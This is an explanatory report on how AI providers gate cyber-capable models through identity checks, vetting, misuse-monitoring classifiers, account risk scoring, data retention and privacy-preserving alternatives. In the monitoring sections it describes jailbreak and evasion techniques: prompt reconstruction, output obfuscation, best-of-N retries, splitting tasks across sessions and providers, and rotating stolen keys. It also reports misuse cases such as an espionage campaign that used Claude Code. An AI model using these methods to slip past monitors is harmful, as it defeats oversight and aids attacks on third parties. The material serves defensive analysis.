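A privileged account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, so providers require more protection for it. OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Anthropic's API keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, which would have shortened the earlier case in which an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. Defense Access will stop allowing API keys on 15 December 2026.

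These measures do much less against someone who already has permission. A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

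David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised, because he thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2.5% with 25 people and 86% with 2,000. Anthropic's user limits therefore help, as do the background checks it requires for the two higher tiers. But the limits apply to each organisation, so a hundred organisations with 25 users each would still add up to 2,500 people.

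### People who cannot qualify

Vetting favours established organisations with extensive records. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company, however skilled they are. Anthropic has a route to Red Team Access for smaller testing firms that lack the usual proofs, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. These firms need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A good firm less than a year old may therefore have to wait.

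Anthropic says that ordinary users can still review code and patch known flaws without joining the programme. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one they qualify for while they wait, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Reviews for Red Team Access have been taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

Better paperwork may not help a researcher whose country counts against them. Anthropic said in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This caution is reasonable for a model that can find serious flaws, but it can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The US government also has a say in reviews for Specialized Access,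 and it had a say in which organisations got Mythos 5 back after the June shutdown.

More organisations outside the United States have gained access over time. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only in the United States, but opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

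Defenders who do not qualify can sometimes get the results without direct access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, in August the company let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. An approved security firm can also use Claude on a client's behalf, as long as the client receives only finished work and never prompts the model. These options may be enough for a small company that wants its software checked, but not for an independent researcher who wants to investigate flaws for themselves.

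## Monitoring use for signs of misuse

Identity checks and vetting let some attackers through, so providers also watch how people use their models. Monitoring usually starts with a classifier that reads each request and answer. The provider then adds up the classifier's warnings for each account over time, looks for links between accounts, and passes the most suspicious cases to human reviewers. Each step uses more evidence than the one before but takes more resources per case, so it has to handle fewer cases.

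### Classifying requests and answers

Anthropic's earlier classifiers worked in pairs, with one reading the user's prompt and the other reading the model's answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that can evade this setup. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so a classifier that sees only the answer may mistake it for a recipe.

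Such tricks tend to make the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker who keeps looking can find a disguise that reduces the model's performance even less.

The company's researchers responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first and keeps checking while the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. But this classifier is a language model, and running it on every exchange took about 50% more compute than running the earlier pair of classifiers.

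To save money, the researchers added a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal numbers that the main model already computes to write its answer. The probe only has to multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

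The probe uses a running average of its scores so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a false alarm. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and refuses if the result is too high. A false alarm from the probe uses only a little extra computing time, so the researchers can make the probe oversensitive. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak.

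### What the tests found

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) |
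|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages without a probe | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The newer classifiers cost 3.5% as much as the earlier pair, so a provider has little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

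The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on very few successful attacks. If the system were no better than the earlier pair, testers would find three or four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. Testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions, in roughly 1,736 hours on the final system. But bounty testers had also found none against the two-stage system that had no probe, and outside experts with automated tools later broke it.

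The researchers also replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. With only the probe in place, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This is the closest figure in the paper to a catch rate, but attackers in recorded exchanges cannot adapt to a new defence.

The final system ran silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correct refusals, so it is not a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many of those queries were harmful, so the share of harmless queries refused could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05%. The result also applies only to the weapons topics for which they trained the classifier. Hacking requests are harder to classify because, as with the React flaw, an honest request and a malicious one can be identical.

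### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more honest users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose the threshold at which its classifiers block cybersecurity requests. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender. Anthropic also deliberately blocks a range of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

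Lowering the threshold helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score 80 or more. If the threshold is 80, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 10 points lets through a dangerous request that would have scored 85. If the threshold is 50, the same jailbreak only lets through requests that would have scored between 50 and 60, which are probably harmless. To get the dangerous request through, the attacker must lower its score by more than 35 points.

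Anthropic therefore distinguishes jailbreaks by how serious they are. A minor one reaches only into the margin or slightly beyond, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Even a minor jailbreak can lead the company to block more legitimate work, as it did with the classifier it added in June 2026.

Blocking more than the clearly dangerous requests, as a safety margin, also affects honest users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, so people asking about symptoms or lab results could still get an answer, though possibly a worse one. In August, the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules used to train the classifier that flags these questions, and retrained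 it. The number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

Most of the biology questions Anthropic had been blocking were therefore harmless by its own later standard. It could have achieved the same drop by raising the classifier's threshold for blocking, but that would probably have let through a larger number of dangerous requests. Retraining is better if it teaches the classifier to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. According to the announcement, the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of these requests than before.

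### Scoring an account over time

Some attacks only become visible over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes slight changes to the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version succeeds. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. The provider could detect the attack from the many failures, but only if it counted them. Anthropic found that one AI developer had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful methods in a larger operation.

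A provider can track warnings with a risk score for each account. For example, if one account in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious accounts trigger a certain warning ten times as often as honest ones, an account with one warning has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. The chance rises to about 1 in 11 after three warnings and about 1 in 2 after four.

This calculation is valid only if each warning is new evidence. A virologist who asks about viruses every day may trigger the same warning repeatedly for the same innocent reason. After four warnings, the score would wrongly show about an even chance of malice. Heavy users also get more false warnings by chance. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests at random, an account that sent 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one flag. A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would lose many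 of its heaviest legitimate users.

A risk score also works best when each account belongs to one person. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. That hour would barely change a risk score averaged over the whole account.

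Stolen keys also make misuse harder to spot. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe using keys found in public software containers. The attacker's software rotated between the keys, so the malicious requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The campaign ran on stolen keys for a month and reached the internal systems of at least 14 organisations.

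### Linking accounts

Attackers can keep each account's score low by spreading their requests over many accounts, as the Alibaba operators did. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops AI models, sent Claude more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days, according to Anthropic. That is about 13 requests per account per day.

To find such groups, a provider can look for accounts that share a payment method, a network address or a schedule. When Anthropic investigated DeepSeek's copying of Claude, it found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several types of account.

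Similar prompts can also be a sign that accounts are linked. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that, but when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability, someone is probably collecting training data.

Any one of these links can have an innocent explanation. Students at a university may share a network address, and a company may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. A provider therefore needs several kinds of link before it treats accounts as one operation. Even then, the group may include people who have done nothing harmful. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, partly to make detection harder.

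### Known patterns and anomalies

Known-pattern detection looks for traces of misuse that the provider has seen before. For example, someone in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Their software always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. After banning the accounts, Anthropic built detectors for these patterns to catch the operator if they returned under another name. This kind of detection makes relatively few mistakes, but it misses new methods, and operators who learn what gave them away can change it.

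Anomaly detection compares an account's activity with normal use, either across all customers or in that account's own history. It can catch a method nobody has seen before, or a thief using a stolen key. But it misses attackers who stay within the normal range, and it flags honest customers who do something unusual, such as launching a product that triples their traffic overnight.

Normal use also changes. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' software kept up several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. That speed was a useful sign of misuse, but it becomes less useful as more honest customers run teams of agents just as fast.

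### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 malicious accounts and 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Catching every malicious account would barely help, because the 1,000 correct flags would still be under 1% of the 100,990 total. Reducing false positives would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless accounts, about 9% of its flags would be correct.

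The provider can also add a second, independent review. If this keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, 855 malicious accounts and about 2,000 harmless ones remain. The review sharply raises the share of flags that are correct, to about 30%, but a provider that banned everyone left on the list would still ban more than two harmless customers for every malicious one. It would also miss 145 of the 1,000 malicious accounts.

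The second review helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the classifier. A reviewer who sees only the same alarming prompt may make the same mistake. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct. Checking all 100,940 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would also take about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

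Human reviewers can consider who the user is and what the work is for. At Anthropic, a small set of approved reviewers can read retained conversations with its most capable models after an automated flag, under rules meant to protect confidentiality. Investigators also start some searches themselves. In one, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

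### Campaigns that Anthropic detected

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and their software divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

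According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attack's persistence eventually exposed it. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It did not publish a start date, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took, but the attackers had time to break into a handful of their targets, including major technology companies and government agencies.

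Anthropic detected the Chinese developer MiniMax copying Claude at an earlier stage, while the operation was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Technical details of the requests pointed to MiniMax, and their timing matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The campaign still collected over 13 million exchanges, which MiniMax would keep even after a ban.

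In May 2026, reviewers looked into a request that a classifier had blocked. A user had asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier blocked every exchange about it, and an automated system might have stopped there, but the reviewers noticed that the work, though apparently civilian, was to take place at a military research institute.

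The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim the scientists meant harm. Monitoring worked well in this case, but enforcement did not keep the operator out for long. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

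Monitoring can also miss an operation until an outsider reports it. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity abroad. By then, the operation was supplying daily content to a local radio station. Published cases cannot show the share of misuse that providers catch, because nobody knows how many similar operations they have missed.

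### What a provider cannot see

The attackers in several of these cases split a harmful task into harmless parts. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building tools to spy on people inside Iran. It refused less consistently when the user broke the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. A group in northern Yemen used the same method to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group still test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

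Comparing sessions can expose this kind of splitting, but some work looks harmless even when a reviewer sees most of it. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with military uses. The manager also had Claude write briefings about avoiding European trade controls, which set this work apart from ordinary purchasing, but a more careful buyer would have written those briefings without Claude.

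An operation can also split its work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. The dating-app network used Claude for its invented people, another model to suggest replies for the real people it employed, and a third to make pictures. The chikungunya platform's developer built a system that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Strict safeguards at one company can therefore move misuse elsewhere. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

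Providers can share what they find, as Anthropic did in both the dating-app and chikungunya cases. But they usually do this after one of them has recognised the operation. If each company sees only harmless parts of it, none has anything to report.

Zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers, creates another gap. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but afterwards the provider has no stored exchanges to compare it with. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its content, and after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

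Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, in force since June 2026, closes only part of this gap. It applies to the Fable and Mythos models, but all but one of the cases in the company's September misuse report involved only older or less capable models. Fable was available for less than three months of the period the report covers, so later reports may differ. Some eligible customers can also use Fable without retention for now, while Anthropic prepares a system that keeps records in the customer's own cloud storage.

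Under that system, automated monitoring looks for misuse across sessions and accounts and sends warnings directly to the customer, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. This should work well for a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly for a reseller that knowingly serves banned users, because the warning would go to the company responsible. The system's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI is testing an alternative in which OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without keeping customers' data.

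Providers cannot monitor a model that someone runs privately. A researcher in China who was building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could observe only the use of Claude. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model for its investigation. If an attacker used only a model run this way, no provider would have records to examine.

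## Limiting the cost to privacy

Identity checks record who users are, and monitoring records what they ask. Most of these users have done nothing wrong. How much privacy they lose depends on who holds the records, for how long, and who else can get access to them.

### Where the data goes

A user who takes Anthropic's identity check sends Persona a photo of an ID and usually a selfie. The ID shows a name, a date of birth and a document number, and often a home address. Persona may collect much more, depending on what its client orders. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the user's IP address and device details, account information from their mobile carrier, and data from credit bureaus, utility companies, national ID registries and social media. The policy covers every client, and Anthropic says it asks for the minimum it needs, so Persona probably collects only part of this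 from Anthropic's users.

Persona stores the ID and the selfie, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy them. But Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it sets the rules for the data, including how long Persona keeps it. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention period, whereas Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, promises to have images deleted immediately after processing. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* does set time limits for chats on consumer accounts, though legal duties can extend them.

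| Data | Who holds it | Longest stated period |
|---|---|---|
| ID photo and selfie | Persona | None published |
| Scans of the face's geometry | Persona | Three years after the user's last contact with Persona |
| Chat the user has deleted | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Chat the user lets Anthropic train on | Anthropic, with identifying details removed | Five years |
| Chat flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic | Two years |
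| Safety scores for a flagged chat | Anthropic | Seven years |

Anthropic may ask for ID when an account is flagged, and it can keep a flagged chat for up to two years. It is therefore likely to keep chats longest for the same people whose passports it can look up.

Both companies hand over data when the law requires it. Persona names warrants and subpoenas, while Anthropic refers more broadly to "valid legal processes". In the United States, a judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant, but a subpoena usually requires less justification.

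### A name joined to a conversation

A passport scan mostly contains facts that the holder's government already has. A chat log may contain questions about an illness, a divorce or a plan to report an employer, but a reader who doesn't know who wrote them can do little with it. Someone with both records can look up what a named person has asked or who asked a particular question, which is as useful to a blackmailer as to an investigator.

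Many chat logs are not anonymous even without an identity check, because paying customers have given their card details and people mention their employer, their town and their children's names. A check still reduces privacy further, because it lets the provider confirm who the author is from an identity document and an image of their face, rather than make a good guess.

Keeping the two records at separate companies, as Anthropic does, protects users from a thief who breaks into only one company. It gives less protection against a court, which can order both companies to hand over their records. Anthropic's staff can also connect the two records when they review an appeal.

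### Leaked documents

Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that mandatory age checks create central stores of biometric data that thieves will inevitably breach. Identity checks for AI systems create the same kind of store.

In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support contractor. The contractor had the photos because its staff used them to review appeals about users' ages. Anthropic says it also looks at verification records to review appeals.

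A much larger breach hit IDScan, which checks IDs for businesses such as car rental companies and entertainment venues. Whittaker (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that hackers had access to its systems from 1 April to 2 September 2026, and that the company estimated 13 to 15 million people were affected. A later filing put the number at 13 million, according to *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026). The sellers of the data advertised 153 million driving licence scans, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026). IDScan has not explained how it reached its estimate. Businesses mostly scanned these IDs in person, but IDScan then stored the scans in its cloud, a practice Techdirt objects to.

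Persona has also had an incident in which about 2,500 of its files were accessible on a server authorised for US government use, though Constantin notes that their sensitivity is still unclear.

Companies can reduce the damage from a breach, though not eliminate it, by deleting documents quickly. Suppose a company checks 1,000 people a day. If it keeps their documents for seven days, as Discord did in a short trial of Persona, it holds about 7,000 people's documents at any time. If it keeps them for three years, it holds about 1.1 million. But an intruder who stays for 150 days, roughly as long as the hackers who breached IDScan had access, can also copy each day's documents as they arrive. The intruder would get about 157,000 people's documents under the seven-day limit and 1.25 million under the three-year limit. Quick deletion is still well worth having, since it cuts the loss by about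 87% in this example.

The threat of lawsuits should also make companies careful. Constantin notes that Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting face geometry without proper consent, and that Facebook settled a class action under this law for $650 million. However, Persona requires US residents to waive class actions. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover $1,000, so if courts uphold the waiver, it removes much of the deterrent.

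### People a named check puts off or shuts out

Some users will avoid sensitive questions if they think their name is attached to them. A provider would have trouble noticing this, because its records don't include the questions users decided not to ask. Anthropic responds that it checks the identity of only a small subset of users. That is reassuring only if users can predict what will trigger a check, and Anthropic's published triggers are too broad for that.

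A leak is worse for people who have a reason to hide. Someone who has fled a violent partner may have their new address on their driving licence. Zach Edwards, a security expert who helped trace the IDScan leak, told Whittaker that the leak was particularly damaging because it linked names, addresses and photos. A dissident or a whistleblower can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model at home, but they need suitable hardware and will usually get a weaker model.

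Other people have no acceptable document to show. A refugee, or someone whose wallet was recently stolen, may have only a temporary paper ID, which Anthropic doesn't accept. A provider could let an employer or university vouch for them. This would help some people, but those without accepted documents are also less likely to have an institution that could vouch for them.

Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Anthropic and Persona both rule out using verification data for AI training or marketing, but companies can rewrite their terms. Anthropic once let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and its current page limits Persona to providing and supporting "verification and fraud prevention". It is unclear whether the new wording is narrower. The main attraction of the technical remedies is that the provider never receives the data, so it cannot later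 decide to use it differently.

### Proving one fact

The simplest remedy is for the checking company to pass on only the result. Yoti does this for Anthropic's age check, and deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked the user's age. Persona's Relay also sends a business only the result and deletes the supporting information, according to Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026). The user has to trust the checking company to delete the data as promised. The provider loses any way to recognise the person later, so it cannot tell whether someone who passes the check was banned last week.

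The checking company could fix this by sending a code with each pass, computed from the passport number and a secret key. The same passport would always produce the same code, so the provider could turn away a banned person without learning their name. But someone with two passports could get two codes. If a court ordered it to, the checking company could also unmask a user by computing the code for a suspect's passport and looking for a match.

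Users can also carry the proof themselves. Anthropic accepts a single verified fact, "over 18", from Yoti's phone app. In one common design for such credentials, the issuer combines each fact about the user with a random number, scrambles each combination with a one-way function, and signs the list of results. To prove their age, the user reveals that fact and its random number. The provider scrambles them again and checks that the result is on the signed list. It learns nothing from the other entries, which look like random characters. However, the signed list stays the same each time, so two websites that compare records can recognise the same user unless the issuer supplies a fresh credential for each use.

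McConvey (2026) argued in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for credentials like these. Anthropic's identity check cannot currently use them because it does not accept any digital IDs, including mobile driving licences.

### Anonymous tokens

With an ordinary credential, the issuer and the provider may be able to identify a user by comparing their records. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, prevent this. They let the issuer vouch for a user by signing a token without seeing it, so the issuer cannot recognise the token when the user presents it.

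Suppose a company checks users' IDs and gives each person one token for an AI service. It publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the steps are the same:

1. The user's device picks a random token, 31, and a random blinding number, 2. It multiplies 31 by 2³ to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17.
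2. The user passes the ID check and sends the company the 17. The company never sees the 31.
3. The company signs the 17 by raising it to its secret power, 7. The remainder is 8, which it sends back.
4. The device divides 8 by the blinding number, 2, to get 4. This is a valid signature on the original token.
5. The user opens an account with the token, 31, and the signature, 4. The provider raises 4 to the public power, 3, and gets 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. This matches the token, so the signature is genuine. The provider then checks that nobody has used the token before.

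The checking company has seen 17 and 8, while the provider has seen 31 and 4. Comparing these numbers doesn't help them identify the user, because any valid token could have become 17 with the right blinding number. (Real systems also scramble the token before signing it, so nobody can start with a signature and work out a token to fit.) The user can still reveal who they are by using the token a minute after the ID check, or by typing their name into a chat.

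This gives honest users and abusers the same strong protection. The provider can close the account opened with token 31, but no one can tell the police who held the token, and the provider cannot recognise the same person if they return with another one.

The strength of a ban then depends on how often the company issues tokens. If each person gets only one, a ban is permanent, but an honest user whose phone breaks also loses access permanently. If everyone gets one token a month and the provider bans each account after 50 harmful requests, one person can make 600 harmful requests a year instead of 50. An operation that needs a million such requests in a year would have to recruit about 1,700 people, compared with 20,000 if every ban were permanent. People can also sell their tokens, which contain no photo that the provider could compare with the user's face.

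The company could go further and issue a separate token for each request, which would stop the provider from linking a user's requests but would also disable monitoring for patterns over time. Tokens are therefore a good way to prove age or limit the number of accounts per person. They are poorly suited to controlling access to a model that writes exploits, because the provider may later need to find out who used it.

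### Monitoring that shows staff less

Providers can also design monitoring to reveal less about users. Software can summarise each conversation, remove names and other identifying details, and group similar summaries, so that staff see only groups above a minimum size. This would probably reveal a copying operation with thousands of accounts, but not one person asking for help with a pathogen, so a provider that relied on grouping alone would miss some of the most dangerous users.

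Another approach is to let software read everything but share very little with staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. The records stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the Anthropic system described earlier, also leaves the records with the customer.

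Both systems make false alarms harder to resolve. OpenAI may see a severe biology alert from a drug company but be unable to read the conversation behind it. It then has to decide from the label alone or ask the customer to share the text. An honest customer has good reason to share it, but a dishonest one can refuse or send a harmless extract.

If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but also warns any customer who is misusing the models.

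In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes encryption and remote attestation as technical guarantees of how a provider's systems handle data, so that customers need not rely on policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a proof about one version of the software does not cover the next.

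Large customers pushed providers towards these systems. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the new models, and that Anthropic changed course in less than three months. Consumers have less bargaining power. OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and Anthropic already kept consumers' chats before the rule. Someone who asks about an illness from a personal account therefore cannot keep the records in their own cloud, as a bank can.

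### Reporting users to the authorities

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explained that US law gives AI companies several ways to report dangerous users but no clear duty to do so. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications, with exceptions for consent, ordinary business and protecting the company's own rights and property. A company can also alert the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. However, companies must report any child sexual abuse material they detect, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention.

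Voluntary reporting lets a company consider the context before giving someone's name to the police. But companies will make different decisions about what to report, and de Mello Barreto worries that some will hand over more than the law requires because the boundaries are unclear. A user banned by one company can also move to another that knows nothing about them.

Lawmakers could make reporting compulsory, as they did for child abuse material. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company's search can count as the government's if officials were sufficiently involved in encouraging it or carrying it out. Federal appeals courts have upheld the child abuse rule because it requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it. California's SB 1047 would have similarly required companies to report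 AI safety incidents within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it.

A company can escape such a duty by stopping its monitoring, moving its models onto users' devices, or adopting encryption that prevents it from reading the requests. Even a well-meaning provider that receives only a category and a severity would have little to report.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to keep records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires this of banks, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. The court noted that the government still needed legal process to see the records, that the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and that the records were clearly connected to law enforcement. Two later rulings held that people generally cannot expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, which seems to include chats with an AI company's system.

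The Supreme Court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned mobile phone location records. Courts have since considered how revealing the data is, how much it covers, and whether people can avoid its collection. De Mello Barreto applies these tests to AI chats and finds that they can be more revealing than location records and that their reach is growing quickly. The third test supports protection least, because people still choose to type a question, though that may change as AI becomes part of ordinary software. If courts follow this reasoning, a law requiring companies to monitor every chat would be open to challenge, while a narrower law would be more likely to survive.

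Accuracy is another reason to keep any reporting duty narrow. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 100,000 accounts to find 950 malicious ones, so a duty to report every flag would give the police the names of about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. If the duty applied only after a good second review, they would get a little over two innocent names for each guilty one. That is still a lot of innocent people, so a sensible law would also require a person to read the conversation before reporting it.

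De Mello Barreto suggests several limits for a monitoring law. Software would scan only for defined catastrophic risks, such as building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure, and companies would not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk. Companies would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Independent boards would watch for any expansion of the monitoring, and people whose data was misused could sue. Police could use what they received only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it contained evidence of another crime. That last limit would probably be the hardest to maintain, because there would be pressure for an exception the first time the evidence concerned a murder.

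## From alert to shutdown of a hosted model

When monitoring raises an alert, a provider has to decide how much to stop. It can refuse a single request, switch off the machines that run the model, or choose something in between. Stronger responses stop more misuse, but they usually affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

### Responses in order of force

| Response | What stops | Who else it affects | How to undo it |
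|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | One reply | Honest users whose requests look dangerous | The user edits the request and tries again |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | The stronger model's help | The same users, who may get a worse answer | The user switches back |
| Slow the account | Bulk use | Everyone who shares the account | The provider lifts the limit |
| End a session | One conversation or one agent's run | Anyone waiting for the result | The user starts again, perhaps losing work |
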